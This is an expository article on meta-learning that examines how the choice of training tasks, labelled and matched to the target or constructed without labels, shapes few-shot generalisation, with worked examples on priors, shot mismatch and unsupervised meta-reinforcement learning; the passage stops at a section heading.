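# How training tasks shape what a meta-learner generalises to, and when tasks built without labels beat mismatched labelled ones

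## What a meta-learner is trained on

Meta-learning, often called "learning to learn", is a kind of machine learning that trains a system on many small problems so that it can later learn a new one from a few examples. An ordinary image classifier trains once, on thousands of pictures of the categories it will have to recognise. A meta-learner trains on a series of small problems, each with its own categories and a few examples of each, and is scored on how well it handles categories that are new to it. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes this as using whole tasks as training examples. The approach is most attractive where data are scarce or costly, as in medicine, robotics and the translation of rare languages (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*, 2023).

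The tasks a meta-learner trains on affect what it can learn later. People can design these tasks from labelled data, usually to resemble the expected use, or a program can generate them from unlabelled data.

### One task, two defensible answers

Suppose a learner receives a red square labelled A and a blue circle labelled B, and must then label a red circle. The answer is A if colour determines the label and B if shape does. Both rules fit the two labelled examples. A learner trained on tasks about shape will output B, and one trained on tasks about colour will output A.

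This small problem is a *task*. Its labelled examples form the *support set*, and the examples the learner is then scored on form the *query set*. An *N-way K-shot* task has N classes and K support examples of each, so the red-circle task is 2-way 1-shot. *Meta-training* is practice on many such tasks, and *meta-testing* is evaluation on new ones. The *task distribution* is the rule or population that tasks come from, and the *target tasks* are those the learner will face in use or at meta-testing.

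More support examples can remove the ambiguity. With a red triangle labelled A and a blue square labelled B added, only colour fits. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) defines when a support set is *sufficient*. It lists every combination of attributes that could define class A and removes each one that a counterexample also has. The support set is sufficient if the remaining definitions all include the query or all exclude it, even if several remain. In the red-circle task, with the blue circle as the counterexample, the remaining definitions are "red", "square" and "red and square". "Red" includes the red circle and the other two exclude it, so the support set is insufficient. A red triangle as a further counterexample would remove "red", and the set would then be sufficient because both remaining definitions exclude the circle.

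Current commercial models still lose accuracy to this kind of ambiguity. Ogata and colleagues generated pictures of animals that combine a shape, a texture and a pattern, and gave each model one positive example and a few negative ones. From the labelled images alone, GPT-6.1 Terra reached a balanced accuracy of 0.714, where chance is 0.5. On the same images, it reached 0.886 when the instructions also explained the elimination rule, named the three attribute categories and said that a single attribute defined the class. Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.748 to 0.904 with the same change. The extra instructions told the models which distinctions can count, which a meta-learner has to learn from its training tasks.

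An older experiment, in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), closely resembles the red-circle task. Each trial used three photographs: a probe object, an object of the same shape in another colour, and an object of the same colour in another shape. The probe was the query and the two matches were the support set. The learners were matching networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object category. Matching networks label a query by its similarity to each support example. They picked the shape match for 70% of the probes in a set of stimuli from developmental psychology, and for all of the probes in a set gathered from the web.

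The matching networks' shape bias came from their *backbone*, the network that turns raw images into features, rather than from the training tasks. The backbone had already been trained as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and with plain nearest-neighbour matching on top, it picked shape 68% and 97% of the time. Across 45 matching networks, the bias followed that of the backbone and stayed constant during meta-training. However, the researchers had frozen the backbone, so the experiment does not show what meta-training does to features that are free to change. They warned that anyone building a one-shot fruit classifier should be careful with such models, since colour often matters more than shape for fruit.

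Text examples can also leave it unclear which feature determines the label. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation. Instructions and more meaningful label words could shift such preferences, but strong ones were hard to overturn.

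### Sampling tasks from a labelled dataset

The standard way to build training tasks requires only a dataset with class labels. A program draws N classes at random, then K + Q examples of each, with K for the support set and Q for the query set. It randomly assigns the task's own labels (A, B and so on) to the classes, so "dog" may be A in one task and D in the next. Ritter and colleagues call this reshuffling critical, because without it a network could learn a fixed link between category and label. Researchers keep some classes out of meta-training and build the meta-testing tasks from those.

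A common benchmark, miniImageNet, has 100 object categories with 600 photographs each, and its usual split gives 64 categories to meta-training. Those 64 yield about 7.6 million different sets of five categories, and each set can produce many tasks that use different images. But all these tasks reward the same kind of distinction, between categories of object. *Task diversity* (how many distinct tasks there are and how much they differ) is therefore separate from *alignment*, which is how far the training tasks reward the distinctions that the target tasks need. For example, a dataset of coloured shapes labelled by shape could produce millions of tasks in which colour varies freely and never helps to predict a label.

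This recipe uses labels only to divide the data into groups. In *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning*, Hsu, Levine and Finn (2018) instead formed the groups by clustering unlabelled images. Tasks whose classes come from human annotation are *labelled tasks*, and tasks that a program generates without annotation are *constructed tasks*.

### Three learners

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, is the method of Finn and colleagues, and what it learns is a starting point. The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, θ. Gradient descent fits them to data by working out how the error L changes with each weight and moving all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. For each training task i, MAML takes such a step on the support set:

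θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here α is the size of the step. MAML then measures the error of the adjusted weights θᵢ′ on the query set, and changes the *original* weights so as to lower the total of these query errors across tasks:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

After many rounds, a few steps from θ on a few examples lead to a good classifier. After meta-training on shape tasks, a step on the red square and the blue circle should lead to a shape classifier. Ordinary MAML gives one classifier per support set, even when the set is ambiguous. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) reports that MAML only ever captured one of the three pairs of attributes that could explain the support set in face tasks.

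*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduces prototypical networks, in which a network f maps each example to a point in a learned space. The prototype cₖ of class k is the mean of its support points, and a query goes to the class with the nearest prototype. The probability of class k for a query x is proportional to exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)), where d is usually the squared Euclidean distance. Meta-training adjusts f until queries tend to land near the right prototype, and the weights stay fixed at meta-testing. With one example per class, the prototype is that example's point. The red circle then gets the label A or B according to whether f places it nearer to the red square or to the blue circle, so anything the learner gained from its training tasks has to be in f.

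Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, can adapt to a new task without gradient steps or explicit prototypes. In *in-context learning*, the model receives the support examples and the query together as one input and outputs the answer without changing its weights. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs, each generated by a new random linear function of 20 variables. On functions it had never seen, its error was comparable to that of least squares, the optimal method for this problem. Memory cannot explain this result, because even the best of the 32 million training functions would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new function, while the transformer's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples.

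The same design works on images. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) feed a transformer 25 pairs of image features and labels (a 5-way 5-shot support set), followed by the features of one query. They contrast this with large language models, where in-context learning emerges as a by-product of training on huge amounts of text. Here in-context learning is the explicit objective, so the researcher decides exactly which tasks the model trains on.

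### Three kinds of mismatch

Meta-learning research usually assumes that training tasks and target tasks come from a single distribution, as Vettoruzzo and colleagues explain. This assumption can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new task. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen, 2025) analyses tasks whose class means all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace of a much larger d-dimensional space. After training on enough of these tasks, a simplified transformer can learn a new one from a number of examples of order k/R⁴, where R is the signal strength, and this number does not depend on d. But the theorem covers only new tasks that share the subspace, and real target tasks may not.

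In the notation of Vettoruzzo and colleagues, a task consists of a distribution of inputs p(x), a rule p(y|x) that links inputs to labels, and a loss function. In an *input shift*, p(x) changes but the rule stays the same, as when a learner trains on photographs and is tested on X-rays, or trains on clean geometric figures and is tested on crayon drawings. Garg and colleagues treat shifts in inputs separately from shifts in functions, and found their transformer reasonably accurate on several kinds of altered input. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reports a mild case with images. Matching networks trained on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets reached 72% accuracy on 10-way 1-shot tasks with handwritten digits from another dataset, compared with about 63% for the features of an ordinary classifier.

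The second kind of mismatch, the one in the red-circle example, is in what the learner has to distinguish, and it can occur even when the pictures stay the same. *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2020) builds tasks from photographs of faces, and the relevant attribute changes from task to task. A smiling face with glasses is a positive example of "wearing eyeglasses" in one task and of "smiling" in another. Meta-training uses attributes such as hair colour, and meta-testing uses attributes that were never relevant to a training label, although the training images may well have shown them.

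Vinyals and colleagues encountered this mismatch when they tested on dog categories. They first removed 118 random categories from ImageNet, trained on the rest, and tested on 5-way 1-shot tasks from the removed categories. Meta-training raised accuracy from 87.6%, the score of the backbone's features alone, to 93.2%. When they instead removed the 118 dog categories and tested on those, the backbone's features scored 59.8% and the meta-trained network 58.8%. The one-point drop, reported without error margins, is weak evidence that the training did harm, but the earlier gain of more than five points had disappeared. The researchers guessed that this was because their training tasks mixed unrelated categories, while a dog task requires fine distinctions among similar ones. They suggested drawing training tasks from groups of similar classes but did not test this.

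Tasks can also differ in format, that is, in the number of classes (ways) or of examples per class (shots), and an exact match is not always best. Snell and colleagues found that prototypical networks usually do best with the same number of shots in training and testing, but benefit from more classes in training. For 5-way 1-shot tests on miniImageNet, they trained on 30-way tasks. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, confirm that matching the number of shots is generally best and offer a modification that makes the method robust to the number used in training. *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners* (2022) gives a geometric explanation. Training with few shots pulls each class into a tight cluster, which limits the effect of an unrepresentative example but leaves little to gain from additional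 ones. Training with many shots raises the best achievable accuracy but makes prototypes unreliable when examples are few.

These mismatches often occur together, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. If a learner trained on 5-way tasks with animal photographs fails on 2-way tasks with X-rays, any of the three could be responsible. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) deliberately separates two of them. Its "rule" episodes change only how labels depend on the concepts in an image, its "shift" episodes change only how the inputs look, and no episode does both.

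### The conjecture of 2018

Hsu and colleagues compared their constructed tasks with labelled tasks that were close to ideal for the test, and the labelled tasks gave better results. They expected the gap to last, since people design labelled tasks to mimic the expected evaluation as closely as possible. Their own task generation was *evaluation-agnostic*, meaning that it used almost no knowledge of the target tasks and gave up some performance in particular uses for breadth. They conjectured that their method might, in principle, do better than meta-learning on labelled tasks drawn from "a misaligned task distribution", but left the investigation to future work.

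The sentence is unclear about which kind of misalignment it means. It probably means a mismatch in what the learner has to distinguish, because Hsu and colleagues assumed that the unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the images in the target tasks, and that an upper limit on the number of classes was known. They also supposed that as the support set grows, evidence from the task itself outweighs what the learner acquired in meta-training, so any advantage of constructed tasks should be largest when examples are few.

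Three positions are relevant to the conjecture. The matching position is that training tasks should resemble the target. As Vinyals and colleagues put it, "test and train conditions must match". If so, the solution to misaligned labelled tasks is better labelled tasks. The evaluation-agnostic position is that a designer who cannot know the target does better with a wide range of constructed tasks than with tasks based on a confident but wrong guess. The features position is that the choice of training tasks matters less than good features from the backbone, which account for most of the success. Ren and colleagues suspect that this is true of the standard benchmarks, where classes are split at random and so the training and test classes share most of their attributes.

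Their face tasks remove that overlap, and the results fully support none of the three positions. On 20-shot tasks with unfamiliar attributes, a prototypical network trained on labelled tasks reached 75.3%. Features learned without labels, using the same nearest-mean rule, reached 77.8%. Training those features further on the labelled tasks raised accuracy to 81.0%, even though those tasks were misaligned with the test tasks.

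## The case for labelled tasks that match the target

In the red-circle task, the support set fits two rules, so the answer depends on the probability the learner assigned to each rule before it had any data. Statisticians call these probabilities a *prior*. The best argument for matching training tasks to the target is that meta-training teaches a prior, and on average no prior does better than the true one, which gives each rule its actual probability among the target tasks.

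### Meta-training as a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive this for learners with memory, which read observations one at a time and predict the next. Let P(θ) be the share of training tasks that follow rule θ, and P(τ|θ) the probability that rule θ produces the sequence of observations τ. Meta-training adjusts the learner's own probabilities π(τ) to make the average of −log π(τ) over the training tasks as small as possible. That average is

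−Σ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ P(θ)P(τ|θ),

and it is smallest when π = P. Such a learner predicts as Bayes' rule prescribes. It weights each rule by its share of the training tasks and by how well it fits the observations so far, then averages the rules' predictions.

Suppose that 90% of the training tasks are about shape and 10% about colour. The red square and the blue circle fit both rules, so the odds stay at nine to one and the learner gives label B a probability of 0.9. If the target tasks have the same proportions, no prediction has a lower expected loss. If the proportions are reversed, the learner gives the wrong label the higher probability nine times out of ten.

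By the same algebra, if target tasks produce sequences with probabilities Q(τ), the mismatch adds Σ Q(τ) log(Q(τ)/P(τ)) to the learner's loss. This is zero if Q = P and positive otherwise.

This extra loss per observation shrinks with more data. In the bound that Ortega and colleagues use, its average after t observations is at most (1/t) log(1/P(θ*)), where P(θ*) is the prior probability of the true rule θ*. If the true rule is behind half of the training tasks, the total extra loss is at most 1 bit. If it is behind one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 bits, which averages 2 bits per observation over 5 observations and 0.1 over 100. But a rule that never occurs in training has a prior of zero, so the bound guarantees nothing, however many examples the learner sees. Hsu and colleagues supposed that a large support set outweighs what the learner acquired in meta-training. By this argument,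 we can rely on that only if the training tasks gave the right rule some probability.

Trained networks can come very close to this ideal on simple problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four involved choosing between two options with unknown payoffs. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. The test tasks came from the training distribution, so the experiment shows that networks learn the prior, but not what they do when it is wrong. The argument applies only approximately to MAML and prototypical networks, which are less flexible because MAML adapts only through a few gradient steps and prototypical networks only by averaging points.

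### A worked example with one observation

A very small problem shows how much the prior can matter. Each task has an unknown number w, and the learner sees one observation y, which is w plus noise with variance 1. Across the training tasks, w has mean 0 and variance v. The best estimate of w is then a·y, with

a = v/(v + 1).

If v is small, true values lie close to zero and a large observation is probably mostly noise, so the learner should shrink it heavily. Training with v = 0.25 gives a = 0.2, and training with v = 4 gives a = 0.8.

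Now let w have variance t in the target tasks. The estimate misses w for two reasons: it shrinks w by the factor a, and it lets through a share a of the noise. The mean squared error is therefore

(1 − a)²t + a².

| Target variance t | Narrow learner (v = 0.25) | Wide learner (v = 4) | Matched learner (v = t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

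Each learner has the lower error on the targets it trained for, and they tie at t = 1, where a matched learner would beat both. A learner with no prior would use y itself as its estimate (a = 1) and have an error of 1.00 in every row. At t = 4 the narrow learner does much worse than that, so a wrong prior can be worse than none. The wide learner stays below 1.00 until t reaches 9. Guessing too narrow therefore does more harm here than guessing too wide, which counts against matching when the designer is unsure of the target.

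With 20 observations per task the choice of prior hardly matters. The narrow learner's disadvantage at t = 4 falls from 1.80 to about 0.10, and the wide learner's disadvantage at t = 0.25 falls from 0.45 to less than 0.01. (With many unknown numbers instead of one, v and t become covariance matrices, and theorists can measure alignment by comparing them.)

A similar result holds when the learner has to act as well as predict. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. In a very long task, a prior that assigns the truth some small probability is enough because the learner has time to correct itself, but it may not have that time in a short task.

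The analysis covers Thompson sampling, an algorithm that repeatedly draws a plausible set of payoffs from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the draw were true. If average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a wrong prior lowers total reward over H steps by at most 2H²ε, where ε is the *total variation distance* between the wrong prior and the right one (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event). With five recommendations and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.5 out of a possible 5. With ε = 0.1, the bound equals the maximum reward of 5, so it guarantees nothing. A designer can therefore tolerate a small mismatch, even in a short task.

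### Training under test conditions

Vinyals and colleagues applied the matching principle to the training procedure as well as to the content of tasks. A learner that will get one example of each new class should train on tasks with one example of each class. They compared three approaches on 20-way tasks with handwritten characters. With one example per class, features from an ordinary classifier reached 69.5% accuracy. A siamese network, which trains on pairs of images and learns whether they show the same character, reached 88.0%. Matching networks, which train directly on few-shot tasks, reached 93.8%. With five examples per class the order was the same, but the gap between the best and worst approaches shrank from 24 percentage points to 9. The comparison supports the principle but does not isolate its effect, because the approaches differ in more than their training procedure and the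 best scores are close to 100%.

Cao and colleagues changed only the number of shots. They trained prototypical networks with the same four-layer backbone on miniImageNet and tested them on 5-way tasks:

| Shots in training | 1-shot test | 5-shot test | 10-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 49.4% | 68.0% | 72.3% |

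In one-shot tests, a meta-learner trained on 10 shots scores almost nine points lower than one trained on a single shot. The opposite mismatch, training on one shot and testing on 10, lowers the score by less than four points.

They use a variance calculation to explain why training with few shots produces tight clusters. If the points of a class have variance s around their mean, a prototype that averages k of them has variance s/k, and the gap between a query and its own prototype has variance (1 + 1/k)s. The factor is 1.1 at 10 shots and 2 at one shot, so a spread that does little harm in 10-shot training causes errors in a 1-shot test. On three image datasets, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was lower when training used more shots, which is consistent with this explanation.

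The last row of the table, for training on a random number of shots, counts against strict matching. Cao and colleagues call this approach mediocre, but with this backbone it is either better than the matched network or within 0.2 points of it in all three columns. With a larger backbone it is about 0.9 points worse in each. A designer who does not know the target number of shots therefore loses little by mixing them, but could lose nine or ten points by training on the wrong number.

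A wrong guess about the number of shots can largely be corrected after meta-training. Cao and colleagues apply a linear transformation to the trained network's outputs that keeps 60 directions, chosen to separate the class means well relative to the spread within classes. This raised the 1-shot accuracy of the network trained on 10 shots from 40.0% to 49.0% without training the network further. They tuned the transformation on miniImageNet, but the same settings gave a similar gain on a larger dataset, tieredImageNet. The transformation works because the features already contain what the 1-shot tasks need, so it could not supply a distinction that the network had never learned to represent.

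### Moving from training classes to new ones

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, point out that the usual image benchmarks are mismatched by design, because the test classes never appear in training. They treat a benchmark as matched only if its training and test tasks are random draws from the same distribution. To study cases between matched and mismatched, they built test tasks in which each class is new with probability λ and is otherwise a training class. The learner gets new images of its training classes when λ = 0 and the standard benchmark test when λ = 1.

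Accuracy never rose as λ grew, for any of the six methods on any of the four image datasets. The ranking of the methods also changed. On miniImageNet, it mostly stayed the same up to λ = 0.2, an average of one new class in a 5-way task, and then began to change. Most pairs of methods swapped places no more than once. On tieredImageNet, which has 351 training classes instead of 64, the ranking changed at a higher λ.

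When the test tasks most closely matched the training tasks, prototypical networks ranked first of the four meta-learning methods. Two methods that fit a linear classifier to each support set, one by ridge regression and one with a support vector machine, ranked second and third, and a simplified MAML ranked last. When the test tasks had only new classes, the support vector machine method ranked first and prototypical networks fell to third. The differences were often only a point or two, about the size of many improvements that researchers report for new methods.

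Two further results support matching more directly. Snell and colleagues found that prototypical networks benefit from training on more classes per task than the test has. Setlur and colleagues found that this helps on new classes but hurts on the training classes, where a network trained on 5-way tasks does better on 5-way tests. So a mismatch in the number of classes per task helped only when the classes themselves also differed. Setlur and colleagues also tested two methods that begin with ordinary classifier training. Both beat all four meta-learning methods on new classes, but neither beat the best of the four on the training classes. Standard benchmarks may therefore understate how much training on tasks helps when those tasks match the test.

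### Measuring mismatch with attributes

λ is a rough measure of mismatch, since a new class may be very similar to a training class or very different from all of them. *Task Attribute Distance for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares classes by attributes such as wing colour or beak shape. If 90% of one bird species and 20% of another have striped wings, the two species differ by 0.7 on that attribute. The distance between two classes is the average difference over all attributes. To measure the distance between two tasks, the method pairs each class in one with a class in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, then averages the distances over the pairs. A target task's mismatch is its average distance from the training tasks, which can be calculated without a trained model.

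Hu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in a new task, under assumptions such as the independence of attributes within a class. The limit depends on this average distance. They then tested the measure on 2,400 new tasks from a dataset of bird species and 2,400 from a dataset of scenes. For six methods, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as distance grew. Extra examples helped most on distant tasks. For one method on the bird tasks, going from one example per class to five added about 10 points of accuracy at a distance of 0.14 and about 15 at 0.20. The argument about priors predicts this pattern, because extra examples correct a prior more when it is further from the truth.

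Most of these experiments use a faster approximation, which averages the attributes of all classes in each task and compares the two averages. It can miss the mismatch in the red-circle example. For example, one task might separate squares from circles, with half of each red and half blue, while another separates red objects from blue ones, with half of each square and half round. In both tasks, half of all the objects are red and half are square, so the approximate distance is 0, although the exact distance is 0.5.

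The approximation may also reflect how hard a task is. A task with five similar species is far from typical training tasks because its average profile is unusual, but any learner would also find those species hard to tell apart. The straight-line relationship is therefore weaker evidence for matching than it appears.

Bringing the training tasks closer to the target had mixed results in an experiment by Hu and colleagues. They trained five methods on the 100 classes of miniImageNet and tested them on birds, using attributes that an image-and-text model had assigned automatically. They then removed the 36 classes that appeared most often in the less related tasks and trained again. Two methods improved, by 1.7 and 3.1 points, and three got worse, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Removing classes also made the training tasks less diverse, and the two effects cannot be separated in this experiment.

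### What a designer can know

One objection is that matching requires knowledge of the target. Cao and colleagues note that in real use nobody can expect to know the number of support examples in advance. Setlur and colleagues add that without seeing any test tasks, it is hard to judge the degree of mismatch and therefore to predict which method will do best. Even choosing which saved version of a network to use becomes a guess. On one benchmark, the version that did best on validation classes scored between 0.7 and 1.2 points lower than the best version available.

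A wrong guess about the tasks themselves can lower accuracy far more. Setlur and colleagues simulated an online shoe shop in which each shopper is a task and likes shoes with a particular pair of attributes, such as a high heel and an open toe. With five examples per class, a prototypical network reached 86.6% accuracy on new shoppers from the training population and 74.7% on shoppers whose preferences involved a separate set of attributes. With ten examples per class, the gap narrowed from 11.9 points to 7.9. Some of the gap may exist because the second set of attributes is harder to recognise.

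But the objection is often too strong. The shoe shop does not need to know what its next customer will like if it can sample from the customers it already has. Similarly, in handwriting recognition, Setlur and colleagues treated each of about 3,500 writers in a dataset as a task and split the writers at random, so the training tasks matched the test tasks without anyone describing the target. The sample does have to be large enough, since a learner can overfit to a few tasks even when they match. In the shoe shop example, the network's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 77.7% when it trained on 50 shoppers instead of 1,000.

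Rough knowledge of the target can also be enough. In the one-observation example with t = 1, a designer who guesses double or half the true variance gets an error of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a perfect match and 1.00 for a learner with no prior.

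## The case for tasks that assume nothing about the target

Sometimes a designer has neither a sample nor a rough idea of the target tasks. A warehouse robot, for example, could practise for months before anyone decides which jobs it will do. A bad guess about those jobs can waste much of the training. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues observe in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* that meta-trained agents adapt quickly to tasks similar to those they trained on but lose much of this benefit on unfamiliar ones.

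In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) propose minimising the worst-case loss in this situation, rather than the average loss over a known population of tasks, which the argument for matching is based on. They prove that under certain conditions the best preparation is to train on all possible tasks equally.

### Searching for an unknown goal

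The setting is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as a robot's position and joint angles, and takes an action that leads to a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Each attempt, called an *episode*, lasts a fixed number of steps, and then the agent starts again. *Regret* is how much less reward a learner collects while learning a task than the best possible learner would.

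In the simplest tasks, the agent gets a reward only if it ends the episode in a particular goal state. It does not know which state is the goal, so it has to search. Gupta and colleagues assume that the same actions always lead to the same state, so once the agent has found the goal, it can return there every time. Its regret is then the number of episodes it spends searching.

Let ρ(s) be the probability that an episode of exploration ends in state s. If s is the goal, the search takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a four with a die. If p(s) is the share of tasks that have s as their goal, the expected search time is

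Σ p(s)/ρ(s).

A designer who knows p can choose the best ρ. The probabilities must add up to 1, so visiting one goal more often means visiting others less. Moving a small amount of probability δ to goal s saves about δ·p(s)/ρ(s)² episodes. At the best allocation no such move helps, so p(s)/ρ(s)² must be the same for every goal, which makes ρ(s) proportional to √p(s). Searching in direct proportion to p does worse. Every term in the sum is then 1, so a search over n goals takes n episodes on average, and the designer gains nothing from knowing p.

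A designer who does not know p can choose uniform search, with ρ(s) = 1/n for every goal, which finds the goal in n episodes on average, whatever p is. Any other search visits some goal with probability below 1/n, and if all the target tasks have that goal, the search takes more than n episodes on average. Uniform search therefore has the lowest worst-case regret. A learner can acquire it by training on tasks in which every goal is equally common, since the square root of a uniform training distribution is also uniform.

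### Ten goals

Suppose there are ten possible goals, and a designer expects goal 1 in 90% of tasks and each of the others in one task out of 90. The best search under these expectations ends half of its episodes at goal 1 and one in 18 at each of the others. The first column of figures in the table gives the average length of this search in episodes. The second column is for a more cautious designer, who trains with goal 1 in half of the tasks and gets a search that ends a quarter of its episodes there.

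| Target tasks | Goal 1 in 90% of training tasks | Goal 1 in 50% of training tasks | All goals equally common in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 in 90% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 10 |
| All goals equally common | 16.4 | 11.2 | 10 |
| Never goal 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 |

If goal 1's true share is q, the confident designer's search takes 2q + 18(1 − q) episodes, which is less than the 10 for uniform search only if q is above one half. The designer can therefore overestimate goal 1's share by up to 40 percentage points and still do better than uniform search. The cautious designer's search is faster than uniform search whenever q is above one quarter, and at most two episodes slower otherwise. So a designer with some knowledge of the target can rely on it partly, rather than fully or not at all.

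These figures also depend on the learner forgetting where it has already looked, which is an odd feature. Eysenbach and Gupta (2020) acknowledge in a blog post on the work, *Unsupervised meta-learning*, that the proof covers only learners without memory. They expect learners with memory to perform better and say that other training tasks may suit such learners best.

In the ten-goal example, memory removes most of the advantage of uniform training. A learner that tries each goal at most once, in random order, needs 5.5 episodes on average wherever the goal is. One that tries goal 1 first and then the others in random order needs one episode if the goal is there and six on average if it is not. This designed search averages 1.5 episodes if the confident designer is right and 5.5 if all goals are equally common, so it is now faster on average than uniform search whenever goal 1's true share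 is above one tenth. Uniform search still has the better worst case, but by half an episode instead of eight.

### From skills to tasks

In a realistic environment, nobody can list the possible goals. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot common in this research, has a state of 111 numbers, and many combinations of them are physically impossible. Gupta and colleagues therefore need a way to generate varied goals from the agent's own experience. They give the agent a set of *skills*, each with a label z and its own way of behaving, and maximise the *mutual information* between the label and the state s in which the agent ends up:

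I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s|z)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the skills together reach many different states about equally often. The second is small if a given skill leads to the same state almost every time.

With ten goals and ten skills, the mutual information is highest, at about 3.3 bits, when each skill always ends at a different goal. It is zero if all the skills end at goal 1, because the final state is always the same. It is also zero if every skill wanders at random, because knowing the skill doesn't help predict where the agent will end up. At the maximum, choosing a skill uniformly at random also chooses a goal uniformly, so the skills can serve as the training tasks that the worst-case argument supports.

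In practice, Gupta and colleagues use DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The program picks a label at random, and the agent acts on it. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at the states the agent visits and estimates the probability D(z|s) of each label. The agent earns more reward in states where the discriminator recognises its label, so different skills come to occupy different parts of the environment. Gupta and colleagues then discard the skill policies and keep the discriminator. Each label becomes a task with the reward

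r(s) = log D(z|s),

and MAML trains on these tasks. With 20 labels, the task for label 7 gives a reward of about −0.1 in a state where the discriminator is 90% sure of that label, and about −3.0 in a state where it can only guess.

DIAYN falls short of the theoretical ideal because it produces distinct tasks without guaranteeing that they cover the environment evenly. With 20 skills, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. It reaches that limit once the discriminator can tell all 20 apart, even if the skills leave most of the environment unexplored.

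Gupta and colleagues also tried a much simpler way to generate tasks, in which the discriminator keeps its random initial weights. Each label then rewards an arbitrary pattern of states. Levine (2018) emphasises in workshop slides that these rewards are random functions of the state, not random policies. The agent still has to find out which states give high reward and learn how to reach them.

### Experiments in three simulated environments

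Gupta and colleagues tested both kinds of constructed task in three environments. The agent moves a point directly in 2D navigation, controls a two-dimensional running robot with six motor signals in HalfCheetah, and controls a four-legged robot with eight in Ant. The target tasks were to reach given positions in 2D navigation and Ant, and to run at given speeds in HalfCheetah. DIAYN produced 50 skills for 2D navigation and 20 for each of the other two.

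Agents meta-trained on DIAYN tasks learned the target tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, in all three environments. They also did better than agents that had first practised seeking out novel states. Agents that started from the best DIAYN skill and then continued training on the target task did poorly, although they had benefited from the same exploration. The advantage therefore came from meta-training on the tasks and not just from exploring the environment. More meta-training also led to faster learning on the target tasks.

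Random rewards clearly improved on learning from scratch in 2D navigation and Ant, but helped less as the tasks got harder. Gupta and colleagues conclude that DIAYN's choice of tasks cannot explain the whole benefit, since an agent learns something about how to move by practising with almost any reward.

Handcrafted tasks that matched the target were still the strongest preparation. In 2D navigation, agents trained on them learned faster at first, but agents trained on DIAYN tasks caught up after about 100 steps. The DIAYN agents also caught up quickly in HalfCheetah. In Ant, the hardest of the three environments, the agents trained on handcrafted tasks stayed ahead. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a better way of generating tasks would help there.

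In the comparison closest to Hsu and colleagues' 2018 conjecture, Gupta and colleagues used another set of handcrafted tasks, deliberately misspecified. They report that these often performed worse than the constructed tasks, and present this as a benefit of learning the task distribution. This is the outcome Hsu and colleagues conjectured, though in control rather than image classification. However, the text does not explain how the handcrafted tasks were misspecified, and almost any constructed tasks will beat handcrafted ones that are wrong enough. In the ten-goal example, a designer who expected goal 1 in 90% of tasks still came out ahead when the true share was 60%, but well behind when it was 10%. The experiment shows that constructed tasks can win, but does not establish how wrong the handcrafted tasks must be for that to happen.

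The DIAYN tasks were a poor match for the target. Many involved jumping or falling, which were irrelevant to the tests, and they did not fully cover the target positions or speeds in any environment. They still helped, which suggests that this kind of training tolerates a fair amount of mismatch. But the experiments do not test the worst-case theorem directly, because they measure average performance over 20 target tasks, mostly from earlier work, while the theorem is about the least favourable possible tasks.

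### Is there a free lunch?

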